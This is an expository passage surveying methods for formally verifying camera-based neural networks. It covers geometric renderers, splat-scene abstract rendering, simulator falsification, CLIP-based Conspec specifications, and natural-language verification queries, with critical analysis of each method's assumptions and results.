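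In most of these studies, a computer program produces the "real" camera images. The taxiing images come from a flight simulator, the world models for braking learned from a driving simulator, and a few lines of drawing code produce the images of the pole, the hill and the pendulum. The measured distances therefore show how well one program imitates another, and do not include the further gap between the simulator and a real runway or road. Akinwande and colleagues list training on real camera images as future work.

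## Are renderers and simulators better sources of inputs?

A renderer is a program that calculates an image from a description of a scene. Its inputs are quantities such as the distance to a sign in metres, the height of the sun in degrees, and the camera's pose (its position and direction). Unlike a ball of latent codes, a region of these inputs has a plain meaning, such as "between 5 and 40 metres away, with the sun at least 10° above the horizon". The description also fixes the correct answer. If the scene contains a "30" sign, the answer is 30 in every image, whereas a generator may gradually turn the sign into an "80".

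A renderer also avoids the problem of describing every possible stop sign in pixels, because it calculates the image from a known scene using geometry and some assumptions about light. A detector has to infer the scene from the image.

### Dividing the camera's positions into tiles

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, define correctness with a set $S$ of states of the world, the set $g(s)$ of images that a camera could record in state $s$, and the correct output $\lambda(s)$. The error of a network $f$ on an image $x$ is then

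$$e(x) = \max_{s \in S:\; x \in g(s)} |f(x) - \lambda(s)|.$$

The formula takes a maximum because several states may produce the same image, and the network cannot be right about all of them if their correct outputs differ. Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, bounds this error for every image the camera could record:

1. Divide the states into small cells, called tiles.
2. For each tile, find the lowest and highest correct output, $l$ and $u$.
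3. Calculate the range of values that each pixel can take within the tile.
4. Use a verifier to find the lowest and highest output, $l'$ and $u'$, that the network can give on images within those ranges.
5. The error in this tile is at most $\max(u' - l,\; u - l')$.

For example, if the correct output ranges from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's output ranges from 9.8 to 10.4, the error is at most 0.4. Even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.1, the width of the tile.

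Yang and Rinard tested this on a network that estimates a camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from a 32 by 32 pixel grey image of a straight road. On their suggested scale, the offset reaches 2 metres on either side of the centreline, and the angle reaches 60° either way. Step 3 is easy here because pixels in the upper half of the image always show sky, and each pixel in the lower half shows one point on the road, whose brightness depends only on how far left or right it lies. For each of these lower pixels, the step only requires finding the leftmost and rightmost points it can show as the offset and angle vary within the tile.

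With 960,000 tiles, each half a centimetre by 0.1°, the calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the offset error never exceeds 63 centimetres and the angle error never exceeds 7.1°. For 99% of the states, the bound on the offset error was below about 13 centimetres. Sampling found actual errors of 46 centimetres and 4.1°, so the large worst-case bounds come mostly from the network rather than the method.

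Each additional parameter multiplies the number of tiles. Varying the height of the sun in 100 steps would increase the total time from 15 hours to about two months. Larger tiles do not necessarily reduce the total time, because more ReLUs can switch within each one. The total time rose again when tiles were larger than 1 centimetre by 0.2°.

Eleven numbers, including road width, camera height and line brightness, describe this world completely. It has no shadows, other cars or worn paint. The proof does not cover these, but anyone who reads the list of numbers can see that they are missing.

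### A camera written as a network

Tiler computes each pixel's range before verification starts, which loses the relationships between pixels. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) keeps them by rewriting the camera as a ReLU network and placing it in front of a controller that lands an aircraft. In the composed network, the camera part's weights come from the focal length and the runway's dimensions rather than from training.

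Perspective is the main obstacle, because a point at sideways position $X$ and distance $Z$ appears in the image at a position proportional to $X/Z$, and a ReLU network cannot divide exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft by where the ends of the runway appear in the image, instead of by its altitude, distance and pitch. Each description determines the other. This moves the division into the equations of motion, which a separate part of the method handles.

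The network then only has to find the pixels that a line between two known image points passes through. It checks whether the line crosses any of a pixel's four edges. A crossing occurs when the ends of the line lie on opposite sides of the edge, and the ends of the edge lie on opposite sides of the line. Both conditions compare the signs of two numbers, and ReLUs can do that, because

$$|a+b| - |a| - |b| = 0 \;\text{ exactly when } a \text{ and } b \text{ do not have opposite signs}, \qquad |x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

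One of the conditions also needs products of coordinates, which the method supplies as an extra input. The whole test takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or 17,408 per line for a 16-by-16-pixel image.

The controller had two layers of 128 neurons, and its input was a noiseless black-and-white image of only the two runway edges. Verification took an average of 76 seconds per region of states. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the aircraft avoids a specified unsafe region, but the analysis covers only 20 steps, or two seconds of flight.

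In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) extend the idea to other flat objects. They describe a stop sign as eight polygons, calculate its black-and-white image from any camera pose, and train a network to recover the pose from the image. Their bound on the network's error allows for up to $\bar n$ wrong pixels anywhere in the image. This adds $L\bar n$ to the bound, where $L$ limits how much each wrong pixel can change the estimate. A large object in front of the sign or a change in lighting across the whole image exceeds this allowance, and snow that buries the lower half of the sign presumably would too. In a test on real images from an event camera, which records changes in brightness, the errors agreed with the certified bound.

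The method also detects whether the sign is present by rendering it from a grid of poses near the estimate and looking for a match. The proof that the grid misses no pose has a gap, because it assumes that camera movements below a constant size never change the black-and-white image. Any large movement is a series of small ones, so under this assumption the image could never change at all. The bound on the pose error uses the same constant, so it may also need repair.

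### Scenes fitted to photographs

Geometric models suit structured settings such as runways and road lanes but work poorly elsewhere, as Geng and colleagues point out. A garden, for example, is hard to describe with polygons. A Gaussian splat scene instead consists of thousands or even a million soft, coloured blobs. Software adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and opacities until the rendered images match a set of photographs, and can then render the scene from new poses. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calculates upper and lower bounds on the colour of each pixel that hold for every camera pose in a given range. A verifier can use these bounds to define the set of inputs to a network.

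If blob $i$ has colour $c_i$ and opacity $a_i$ at a given pixel, the pixel's colour is

$$\sum_i c_i\, a_i \prod_{j \text{ in front of } i} (1 - a_j).$$

Determining which blobs are in front is hard because their order can change as the camera moves. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in a later paper also called *Abstract Rendering*, give the example of two white blobs with opacities 0.8 and 0.5, at depths $x$ and $x+1$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The blob at depth $x$ is always in front, so the pixel's brightness is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. A method that tracks each depth separately gets the ranges −1 to 1 and 0 to 2, which overlap, so it cannot determine which blob is in front. If it then bounds the front and back opacities separately, each ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, and the upper bound on the brightness is $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$, which is brighter than white. Abstract rendering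 instead compares the depths in pairs. The difference $(x+1) - x$ is always 1, so the order is known and the method gets exactly 0.9.

Ji and colleagues extended the method to neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a neural network gives the colour and density at each point of the scene. They verified three networks, including a classifier, on rendered objects. For the classifier, the camera circles the object at a fixed height and distance. They divided the circle into 62,832 intervals, each about 4 millimetres long for the airplane. For the other two networks, the camera moves along a straight line. The table shows results for splat scenes.

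| Network | Object | Intervals correct in samples | Intervals proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Airplane | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Classifier | Car | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 hours |
| Classifier | Truck | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |
| Pose estimator (20% tolerance) | Airplane | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6 hours |
| Object detector | Airplane | 81.5% | 51.4% | 7 hours |

The difference between the two percentages comes from failures that the samples missed and from loose bounds. The bounds can be very loose unless the intervals are tiny. In an airport scene with 878,217 blobs, Li and colleagues let the camera move in every direction without dividing the range, and the bounds were on average nine times as wide as the variation in samples. Like Tiler, the method bounds each pixel separately.

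Only the camera moves in these experiments. The light and weather stay as they were in the images used for fitting, so a scene fitted on a dry day contains no snow.

### Do fitted scenes match real photographs?

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs assume the fitted scene accurately represents reality. Some of the scenes do not come from photographs. The garden is a real place, but Li and colleagues fitted the airport to images from a simulator.

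*QuantileGS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares splat renderings with real photographs taken at new viewpoints. It predicts an upper limit on each pixel's colour error and aims for 90% of pixels to stay within their limits. When it learned the limits only from the photographs used to fit the scene, 69.6% of pixels stayed within them in one standard collection of scenes and 80.1% in another, so the limits made the renderings seem more accurate than they were. The method then adjusts the limits until about 90% of pixels in held-out photographs fall within them. On new photographs, this raised the percentages to 89.6% and 92.1%.

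A user could add such limits to the bounds from abstract rendering, so that the verifier's input set comes closer to including the real photograph. But if 10% of pixels still fell outside the bounds, a 160-by-160 image would have 2,560 of them. The guarantee is also an average over pixels and views, so a particular image may have a much larger share of pixels outside.

Colour errors alone do not show how a perception network will respond. Measuring this would require photographing a scene, rendering it from the same poses, and running the network on both sets of images. The percentages in the table above are for rendered images only.

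### Searching a full simulator

Flight and driving simulators draw shadows, textures and weather in far more detail than the hand-built geometric models. But no verifier can analyse their rendering engines, so researchers have to run the simulators and look for failures, a method called falsification. They can describe a scenario in Scenic, a programming language, with random quantities such as the time of day or the positions of other cars. The VerifAI toolkit then chooses values for these quantities, runs the simulator and searches for a run that breaks the specification.

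In one example from *VERIFAI* (2019), a car uses a neural network to estimate its distance from traffic cones. The search found that the network misses the cones when the vehicle behind them is orange, which leads to a crash. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues applied the toolkit to an experimental Boeing system that follows the centreline of a runway. They found conditions that made the simulated aircraft leave the runway, confirmed the causes with further tests, and retrained the network, which eliminated several kinds of failure.

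Failures found by varying a parameter, such as the colour of a vehicle, are easy to explain and repeat, but the search can find them only if somebody thought to vary that parameter. Such a search also cannot prove that no failure remains, as Santa Cruz and Shoukry note. If 3,000 random runs contain no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% for scenarios drawn in the same way. A guided search finds failures faster, but this calculation does not apply to it because its runs are not a random sample.

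A failure in a simulator may also come from how the simulator renders the scene, so somebody has to reproduce it with a real vehicle. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) takes scenario-based tests from simulation to the real world.

### Checking a verified model against new conditions

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, do without a model of the images. They treat the camera and the perception network as a black box that turns the true state into an estimated one, and describe its errors with probabilities:

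1. **Abstraction:** Record runs of the system in one environment and use them to calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate in each state. The model consists of all systems whose probabilities lie within these intervals.
2. **Verification:** Use a probabilistic model checker to show that even the worst system in the model satisfies the safety property with probability at least $1-\beta$.
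3. **Validation:** Record runs in a new environment, update a prior belief about the probabilities there with Bayes' rule, and calculate the probability $1-\gamma$ that they all lie within the model's intervals.

The result is a nested guarantee. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the system's probability of behaving safely in the new environment is at least $1-\beta$.

Suppose that, in the model, the perception network can get a car's position wrong in 3 to 5% of images. A user then records 1,000 images in fog and finds 40 errors. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that the error rate in fog is between 3 and 5% is about 89%. With 60 errors, it would be about 7%. A low probability means that the proof probably does not apply in fog, not that the car is unsafe there.

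A realistic model contains many such rates, and all of them have to fit. If 20 independent rates each fit with probability 89%, the chance that they all fit is only about 10%, so the check can require a lot of data. Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, following waypoints and driving a car up a hill using a network that estimates the car's position from images. They report that the check reliably distinguished the original conditions from changed ones. The check still depends on the new runs being representative, so data from light fog would not validate the model for a snowstorm.

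### Who can check the assumptions

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe how a proof about a model applies to a real system:

$$\text{the property holds in the model} \;\wedge\; \text{the assumptions are true} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the property holds in reality}.$$

One survey collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. Assumptions about sensors and perception were often vague, and those about neural networks were rarely explicit.

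The strongest argument for a renderer is that other people can read its assumptions. A road engineer who sees Yang and Rinard's eleven numbers can point out that real road lines wear away, whereas nobody can find such an omission by reading a generator's weights. But assumptions that are easy to read may also be obviously false, such as the assumption that a road has no shadows.

For a stop sign in snow, polygons give the sign's outline, and a splat scene gives the snow present in the photographs. A full simulator can produce every kind of snow its programmers wrote, but without a proof. Of these, only a learned generator offers varied snow in a form the verifier can analyze, although the kinds of snow it leaves out are hard to identify.

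| | Geometric renderer | Full simulator | Learned generator | Hybrid (splat scene) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of parameters | Physical, with units | Physical, with units | None for most latent codes; physical if the generator takes a state as input | Physical for the camera, none for single blobs |
| Realism | Low: outlines and flat shades | Detailed, but different from real camera images | Varies; the generators in proofs draw small, simple images | Often close to photographs, with larger errors at some new viewpoints |
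| Coverage | Everything the stated geometry allows | Whatever the author of the scenario includes | Roughly the kinds of variation in the training images, with unknown gaps | One scene, in the light and weather of its photographs |
| Access for the verifier | Complete, for small images and few parameters | None; sampling only | Complete, for small generators | Bounds on every pixel, often loose |
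| Who can audit the assumptions | Anyone who knows the real scene | Simulator developers and scenario authors | Nobody by reading; testers can find some gaps | Readers can check the camera geometry; checking the fit takes new photographs |

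## How does CLIP state a property of an image classifier?

Mangal and colleagues write specifications for image classifiers in a language called Conspec. One specification says that whenever a classifier outputs "truck", the image must show wheels more strongly than ears. They use CLIP to calculate how strongly an image shows each concept.

### The language

A Conspec specification joins two kinds of statement with "and", "or" and "not". The statement $predict(x, c)$ is true when the classifier outputs class $c$ for the image $x$. The strength predicate $con_1 > con_2$ is true when the first concept is more present in $x$ than the second. The truck specification becomes

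$$predict(x, \text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}.$$

"More present" requires a number for each concept. A concept map, written $rep$, takes a concept and an image and returns that number, so that

$$con_1 > con_2 \text{ is true of } x \quad\text{when}\quad rep(con_1)(x) > rep(con_2)(x).$$

Conspec allows any function in this role, and no strength predicate has a truth value until the user picks one. A classifier $f$ therefore satisfies a specification $e$ only relative to a concept map and a set $B$ of inputs:

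$$(f, rep, B) \models e \quad\text{when}\quad e \text{ is true of every } x \in B.$$

With a different map, the same sentence about the same classifier can change from true to false.

The strengths have no natural zero, so the language cannot directly state that a concept is present. Even for a photograph of an empty lake, either "wheels > ears" or its negation is true. The closest substitute is $hasCon$, which requires a concept to be stronger than all the others:

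$$hasCon(x, con) = \bigwedge_{con_i \ne con} con > con_i.$$

Taken literally, this definition lets an image contain only one concept, because "metallic" and "wheels" cannot each be stronger than the other. In one of the paper's examples, an image with both, and without ears, must be a truck or a car. No image meets that condition under the literal definition, so every classifier satisfies the specification. Mangal and colleagues usually avoid this problem by comparing a concept only with those that are irrelevant to the image, but then whoever writes the condition must already know roughly what the image shows.

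### From captions to numbers

To get a concept map from CLIP, they insert the name of a concept into about 70 caption templates, such as "a photo of a … object" or "a blurry photo of a …". CLIP's text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the average of these vectors, $q_{con}$, gives the direction of the concept. Its strength in an image is the cosine similarity

$$rep(con)(x) = \cos\big(g(x),\, q_{con}\big),$$

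where $g$ is CLIP's image encoder. Earlier methods for finding concept directions needed images that people had labelled with each concept, but this one needs only text.

A proof that uses this map has to include $g$ as well as the classifier. CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer with about 80 million parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as in the small transformers that verification tools struggled with in the 2025 competition. Mangal and colleagues therefore leave the encoder out of the proof.

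They first split the classifier into an encoder $f_{enc}$, which turns the image into an embedding, and a head $f_{head}$, which turns the embedding into a class. They then translate the classifier's embedding into CLIP's, using a method from Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. The translation is an affine map, meaning a matrix $M$ and a constant vector $d$, which minimise

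$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big\| M f_{enc}(x) + d - g(x) \big\|^2$$

over a set $D$ of training images. Moayeri and colleagues chose such a simple kind of map because a more flexible one could change the meaning of what it translates. They tested the resulting concept scores on RIVAL10, a dataset of photographs with labelled attributes such as "wheels" and "hairy". Given one image with an attribute and one without, the image with the attribute got the higher score about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

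The new concept map is

$$rep(con)(x) = \cos\big(M f_{enc}(x) + d,\; q_{con}\big).$$

Now the image affects the specification only through $f_{enc}(x)$, because the predicted class and every concept strength depend on nothing else. Mangal and colleagues turn this into a theorem:

$$(f, rep, B) \models e \quad\text{exactly when}\quad (f_{head}, rep', E) \models e.$$

Here $E$ is the set of embeddings that the encoder produces from the images in $B$, and $rep'$ is the concept map applied directly to embeddings. The proof shows that $predict$ and the strength predicate have the same truth value for an image as for its embedding, and that "and", "or" and "not" preserve this agreement. The verifier can then ignore both image encoders and check only the head.

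The theorem refers to the exact set of embeddings that the images in $B$ produce, which nobody knows how to describe. In practice, the user chooses a box in embedding space instead. A proof for the box covers every image whose embedding falls inside it, but the box also contains vectors that no image produces, so counterexamples can be spurious. They are also hard to judge because each one is a list of 512 numbers rather than an image.

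### A small example

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, and the head outputs "truck" when $w_1 \ge w_2$. Let the affine map leave the embedding unchanged, and let "wheels" point along $(1, 0)$ and "ears" along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both directions have length 1, so the two strengths are

$$\frac{w_1}{\|w\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.6\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_2}{\|w\|}.$$

A cosine is not a linear function of $w$, but the two cosines being compared have the same denominator, which cancels. The property "wheels > ears" therefore becomes the linear inequality $w_1 > 0.6\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_2$, which simplifies to $w_1 > 2w_2$.

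To check "truck implies wheels > ears", a solver searches the box for the point that violates it most:

$$\text{maximise } \varepsilon = (0.6\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_2) - w_1 = 0.8\,w_2 - 0.4\,w_1 \quad\text{subject to } w_1 \ge w_2 .$$

If both numbers range from 0 to 1, the specification fails. At $(1, 0.8)$, for instance, the head outputs "truck" but $\varepsilon = 0.24$. The worst point is $(1, 1)$, where $\varepsilon = 0.4$. If $w_1$ ranges only from 0.9 to 1 and $w_2$ from 0 to 0.4, the worst point is $(0.9, 0.4)$, where $\varepsilon = 0.32 - 0.36 = -0.04$. Even there wheels are stronger than ears, so the specification holds throughout the smaller box.

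The real problem is also a linear program, as long as the head is a single linear layer. It has 512 numbers instead of two, a full matrix $M$, and nine inequalities requiring "truck" to score higher than each of the other nine classes. An off-the-shelf solver handled each specification within a few seconds.

### Ten classes and 522 predicates

Mangal and colleagues tested Conspec on RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes. The network under test, a common image classifier called ResNet18, reached 96.73% accuracy on the test images. CLIP reached 98.79% on the same images by picking the class whose caption fit best.

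An attribute counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall) and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 predicates that should hold for trucks, such as "wheels > wings" and "metallic > tail". The ten classes together give 522 predicates.

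The affine map explained 78.6% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of the test images ($R^2 = 0.786$). The test of whether the concept strengths match what people mean was how often each predicate held on test images of its class. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for predicates about text. Results were similar for cars and the other classes, and for the strengths that CLIP calculates directly from the image.

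This validation does not show whether CLIP recognises wheels or only trucks. In CLIP's text space, "truck" is presumably closer to "wheels" than to "ears". An embedding that encoded only the class would then satisfy "wheels > ears" for every truck, even one whose wheels are hidden. A better test would compare trucks with visible wheels to trucks with hidden wheels, which RIVAL10's labels make possible.

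A comparison between two concepts may also be biased from the start. As Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, point out, CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in separate parts of the space. Let $\mu$ be the average image embedding, $z$ the embedding of one image, and $\hat q_1$ and $\hat q_2$ the concept directions scaled to length 1. Then

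$$(\hat q_1 - \hat q_2)\cdot z = (\hat q_1 - \hat q_2)\cdot \mu + (\hat q_1 - \hat q_2)\cdot (z - \mu).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every image, so it favours one concept whatever the image shows. Canizales and colleagues subtract the average from the image embeddings and likewise centre the concept vectors before comparing them, but the 2024 study did not.

### Where the properties held

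For the proofs, Mangal and colleagues kept only predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images. They did not try to prove anything for all possible inputs, since most of those are meaningless noise. Instead, they tried three ways of drawing boxes for each class:

- **All images with this output:** the smallest box that contains the embeddings of every image that the network assigns to the class.
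- **Correct images only:** the same, but without the misclassified images.
- **Groups of similar images:** one box for each group of images that activate the same pattern of neurons, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

The largest violation $\varepsilon$ was smaller for the correctly classified images than for all images, and smaller still for the groups. The paper takes this as a sign that the network follows the specifications more closely where it classifies correctly. But a box around a subset of the images lies inside the box around all of them, so its largest violation can't be greater. The violations would have shrunk or stayed the same even if the network's reasoning were no better on correctly classified images.

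Different groups satisfied different specifications. Only three boxes satisfied all of them, two for trucks and one for cars, and each contained a single image. For a single embedding, a proof adds nothing to running the network once and checking the result. Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible even for networks like ResNet and CLIP, but that the properties hold only in small regions.

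The boxes cause part of the difficulty. In the two-number example, suppose two truck photographs have the embeddings $(0.4, 0.1)$ and $(1, 0.4)$. Both satisfy "wheels > ears". The smallest box around them also contains $(0.4, 0.4)$, which takes its first number from one photograph and its second from the other. The head outputs "truck" there, even though ears are stronger than wheels. With 512 numbers there are far more such combinations, and most probably correspond to no photograph. The paper attributes many of the violations it finds to noise of this kind.

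The same problem affected a separate check of CLIP as a classifier. The boxes for this check were centred on the average embedding of a class and extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in each direction. The solver found a counterexample in every case, with violations that grew from about 0.3 in the narrowest boxes to about 6 in the widest. Violations can exceed 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines, because the linear program leaves out the division by the embedding's length. If the embedding's 512 entries were independent and normally distributed, even the widest box would contain only about one image in 20 billion. Real entries are correlated, so the share is higher, but the narrowest box probably contains no real images, and a counterexample inside it is little evidence of how CLIP classifies photographs.

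### Evidence from the network under test

In Xie and colleagues' stop-sign property, the detector and the car's controller each received the image, so the detector could recognise a sign that the controller missed. The affine map removes this independence because the classifier's own encoder now provides the evidence about what the image contains.

In one example from Mangal and colleagues, CLIP correctly labels a photograph of a plane when it receives the image directly, but ResNet18 outputs "ship". The CLIP caption that best matches ResNet18's translated embedding is also "ship". ResNet18's encoder has given the plane a ship-like embedding, which both the head and the concept map use. A specification that requires ship-like concepts whenever the output is "ship" would therefore probably be satisfied despite the error. The same happens with a photograph of a ship, which ResNet18 labels "frog".

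The theorem implies that this limit is general. If the encoder gives a plane and a ship the same embedding, every Conspec specification has the same truth value for both. Suppose the encoder in the two-number example is broken and produces $(1, 0.2)$ for every image, including photographs of cats. The head then always outputs "truck", wheels are always stronger than ears, and "truck implies wheels > ears" holds for every image.

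A proof in Conspec tests only whether the last layer agrees with the encoder, so it cannot show that the encoder is right. For ResNet18 on RIVAL10, the last layer has 5,130 parameters, while the encoder has millions. The only evidence about the encoder comes from how well the affine map fits and how often the predicates hold on test images. That evidence is useful, since no affine map could make the broken encoder match CLIP. But it is an average over test images, so it cannot rule out an error on a new image.

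A successful check also does not show that the head relies on wheels. The implication only requires wheels to be stronger than ears whenever the output is "truck", and this can be true even if the head bases its decision on the road in the background. Mangal and colleagues nevertheless describe their specifications as a way to establish that a network predicts "truck" for the right reasons.

### Which part makes the mistakes?

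How much this matters depends on how many errors come from the part that Conspec checks. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, estimated this for the same classifier and dataset. They treated CLIP as an oracle and applied the following procedure to each misclassified image:

1. Give the image to CLIP directly, and continue only if CLIP labels it correctly.
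2. Translate ResNet18's embedding of the image and compare it with CLIP's captions for the ten classes.
3. If the best match is a wrong class, count an encoder error. If it is the correct class, count a head error, because the embedding contained enough information for the right answer.

ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP labelled 145 of them correctly. Of those 145 errors, the procedure attributed 61 to the encoder and 84 to the head. If these numbers are right, Conspec checks the head, which causes more than half of the ordinary mistakes.

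To test the procedure, Hu and colleagues damaged the network in known places by giving some neurons random weights.

| Location of the damage | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 61 | 84 |
| All convolutional layers of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Last layer | 101 | 4,571 |
| Third residual block, part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The procedure worked when the damage affected the whole encoder or only the head. When the damage affected a single encoder block, the procedure still attributed 72% of the errors to the head. Some of the 84 errors it attributed to the head in the original network may therefore come from the encoder.

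The result is much clearer for deliberate attacks. Hu and colleagues used a standard attack that causes wrong answers by changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. The attack reduced ResNet18's accuracy to 0%, and the procedure attributed 93% of the errors to the encoder. Conspec's proofs are therefore least informative in the cases where an attacker is most likely to succeed.

### Heatmaps for debugging and monitoring

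The same study also uses strength predicates for debugging. A semantic heatmap is a grid with the 18 concepts along each side. Each cell shows the share of images in a group for which the row's concept is stronger than the column's. Subtracting the heatmap for misclassified trucks from the one for correctly classified trucks shows which concepts the network handles badly. For encoder errors, the largest differences, between 0.25 and 0.45, mostly involved wheels and text. Only eight trucks had encoder errors, so a difference of 0.25 corresponds to about two photographs.

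Hu and colleagues also used heatmaps to monitor the classifier while it runs. For each class, they prepared one heatmap from images that the classifier labeled correctly and another from attacked images that it wrongly assigned to that class. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern of true and false predicates is closer to the second heatmap than to the first. It takes little compute because it does not need to run CLIP's image encoder.

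The monitor detected 68% of images altered by the attack described above and gave false alarms on 21% of clean ones. For a simpler attack, it detected 74% of altered images, with 6% false alarms. A version meant to detect the classifier's ordinary mistakes did much worse. The paper's introduction gives an accuracy of about 80% for both uses, but the results table lists an overall detection rate of 16.3% for mistakes, with false alarms on 4.9% of correct classifications. Because correct classifications are far more common than mistakes, these rates would mean about seven detected mistakes and 59 false alarms among the roughly 1,250 test images. The same table lists a detection rate of at least 50% for every class, which cannot average to 16.3%, so at least some of these figures need clarification.

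The study covers one classifier and one dataset, and it depends on CLIP being right. Hu and colleagues note that changes in brightness reduced CLIP's accuracy to 14.8%.

*CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) applies a similar idea to larger datasets, including ImageNet. Its method chooses which unlabelled images people should label to find a classifier's faults. It calculates how often the classifier fails on training images that contain each concept, then combines these failure rates with other signals, such as the classifier's confidence. On average, it improved the rate of finding distinct faults by 18.3% over existing methods, but this figure is for the whole combination, not the concepts alone.

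Canizales and colleagues test whether the head uses a concept by removing it from the translated embedding, translating the result back into the classifier's own space, and checking whether the output changes. This lets them search for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep the classification or to change it. Many of these sets mix sensible concepts with odd ones. When CLIP classified satellite images, for example, "fairy" was one of the most common explanations for "annual crop".

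Some of these oddities may come from the method. Canizales and colleagues suggest that differences between networks could be due to the quality of the affine maps. Their fast search also assumes that restoring a removed concept never moves the output away from the original class. This assumption held in 53 to 99% of random checks, depending on the network and the class. The sets are therefore good clues for a developer, but not proven explanations.

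### Plans for a larger toolkit

*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025), a self-described research idea paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, proposes combining these methods into a toolkit called SemaLens. SemaLens would use concept scores to measure which conditions a set of test images covers. It would also generate additional images with a diffusion model, locate faults, and raise alarms at run time when a heatmap looks unusual. The paper reports no measurements of how well any of these functions work.

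It includes one worked example, in which a small rover must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. CLIP compares each camera image with captions for "on the path" and "cone reached", and a statement counts as true if the similarity exceeds 0.4. A program then checks whether the sequence of true and false statements satisfies the requirement, and it does from the third image onwards. This monitor avoids the problem with the affine map because CLIP receives the camera image directly rather than an embedding from the network under test. But it depends on a fixed threshold, which Conspec's comparisons between concepts do not need. A single short sequence cannot show how often that threshold gives the wrong answer.

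## How do written sentences become verification queries?

Conspec requires someone to write formulas and choose which concepts to compare. Two methods from 2026 start from ordinary language instead. One turns the sentence "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded" into a set of pixels that may change. The other takes two captions, such as "a photo of a stop sign" and "a photo of a snowy stop sign", and calculates where CLIP's answer changes on the way from one to the other.

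### From a sentence to a box of pixels

A beak appears in a different place in every photograph, so no fixed list of pixels can represent it. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, therefore write a new query for each photograph $x$:

1. **Parse:** A large language model reads the sentence and returns an object ("bird beak") and an action. The experiments allow nine actions, such as removing the object, adding noise to it or making it brighter.
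2. **Locate:** Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description, draws a box around the beak.
3. **Approve:** The user looks at the box. If the user rejects it, the system returns "unknown".
4. **Translate:** A program writes the query
$$\forall x' \in B(x, \text{box}):\; N(x') = N(x),$$
where $N$ is the classifier and $B$ contains every image that results from masking the box.
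5. **Verify:** A standard verifier checks the query. It needs no changes, because this is an ordinary robustness property of one photograph.

The same system handles tabular data, where the second step is only a lookup. "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50" becomes a range for the age column.

Translation changes some of the sentence's meaning. "Classified correctly" becomes "classified as before". The bird classifier is right on about 75% of photographs, and on the rest a proof would show that the wrong answer stays the same. "Occluded" is not one of the nine actions, so the language model has to pick a similar one, such as removal or noise. If removal means painting the box in one fixed colour, $B$ contains a single image, and running the classifier once is enough to check it. If the pixels in the box may take any values, the verifier has to cover many images,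 including patterns that no leaf or twig would produce. *VeriTrans* (2026), which translates written requirements into logic, notes that several logically different formulas may fit the same description, and that choosing between them generally takes domain knowledge or human judgement.

Elboher and colleagues tested the first two steps and judged the results by hand. Two language models identified the object correctly in 85 to 98% of cases and the action in 95 to 100%. The detector did much worse on bird photographs. The table shows how often it found the right region, by whether the language model gave it a full phrase ("the left cat") or just a name ("cat"), and by the detector's confidence threshold.

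| Description | Confidence required | Correct region |
|---|---|---|
| Full phrase | Low | 55% |
| Full phrase | High | 23% |
| Name only | Low | 55% |
| Name only | High | 38% |
| At least one of the four settings | | 83% |

The paper also states that its framework works "without sacrificing soundness or completeness". This is true even though the detector is wrong almost half the time, because soundness covers only the verifier's proof of the query, not whether the query is about the right part of the picture. If the detector draws its box around a branch, the verifier may correctly prove that masking the branch doesn't change the answer, but the user learns nothing about beaks from that proof.

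Such a mistake probably makes the classifier look safer than it is. A good bird classifier should depend more on beaks than on branches, so a verifier is more likely to prove a query about a branch than one about a beak.

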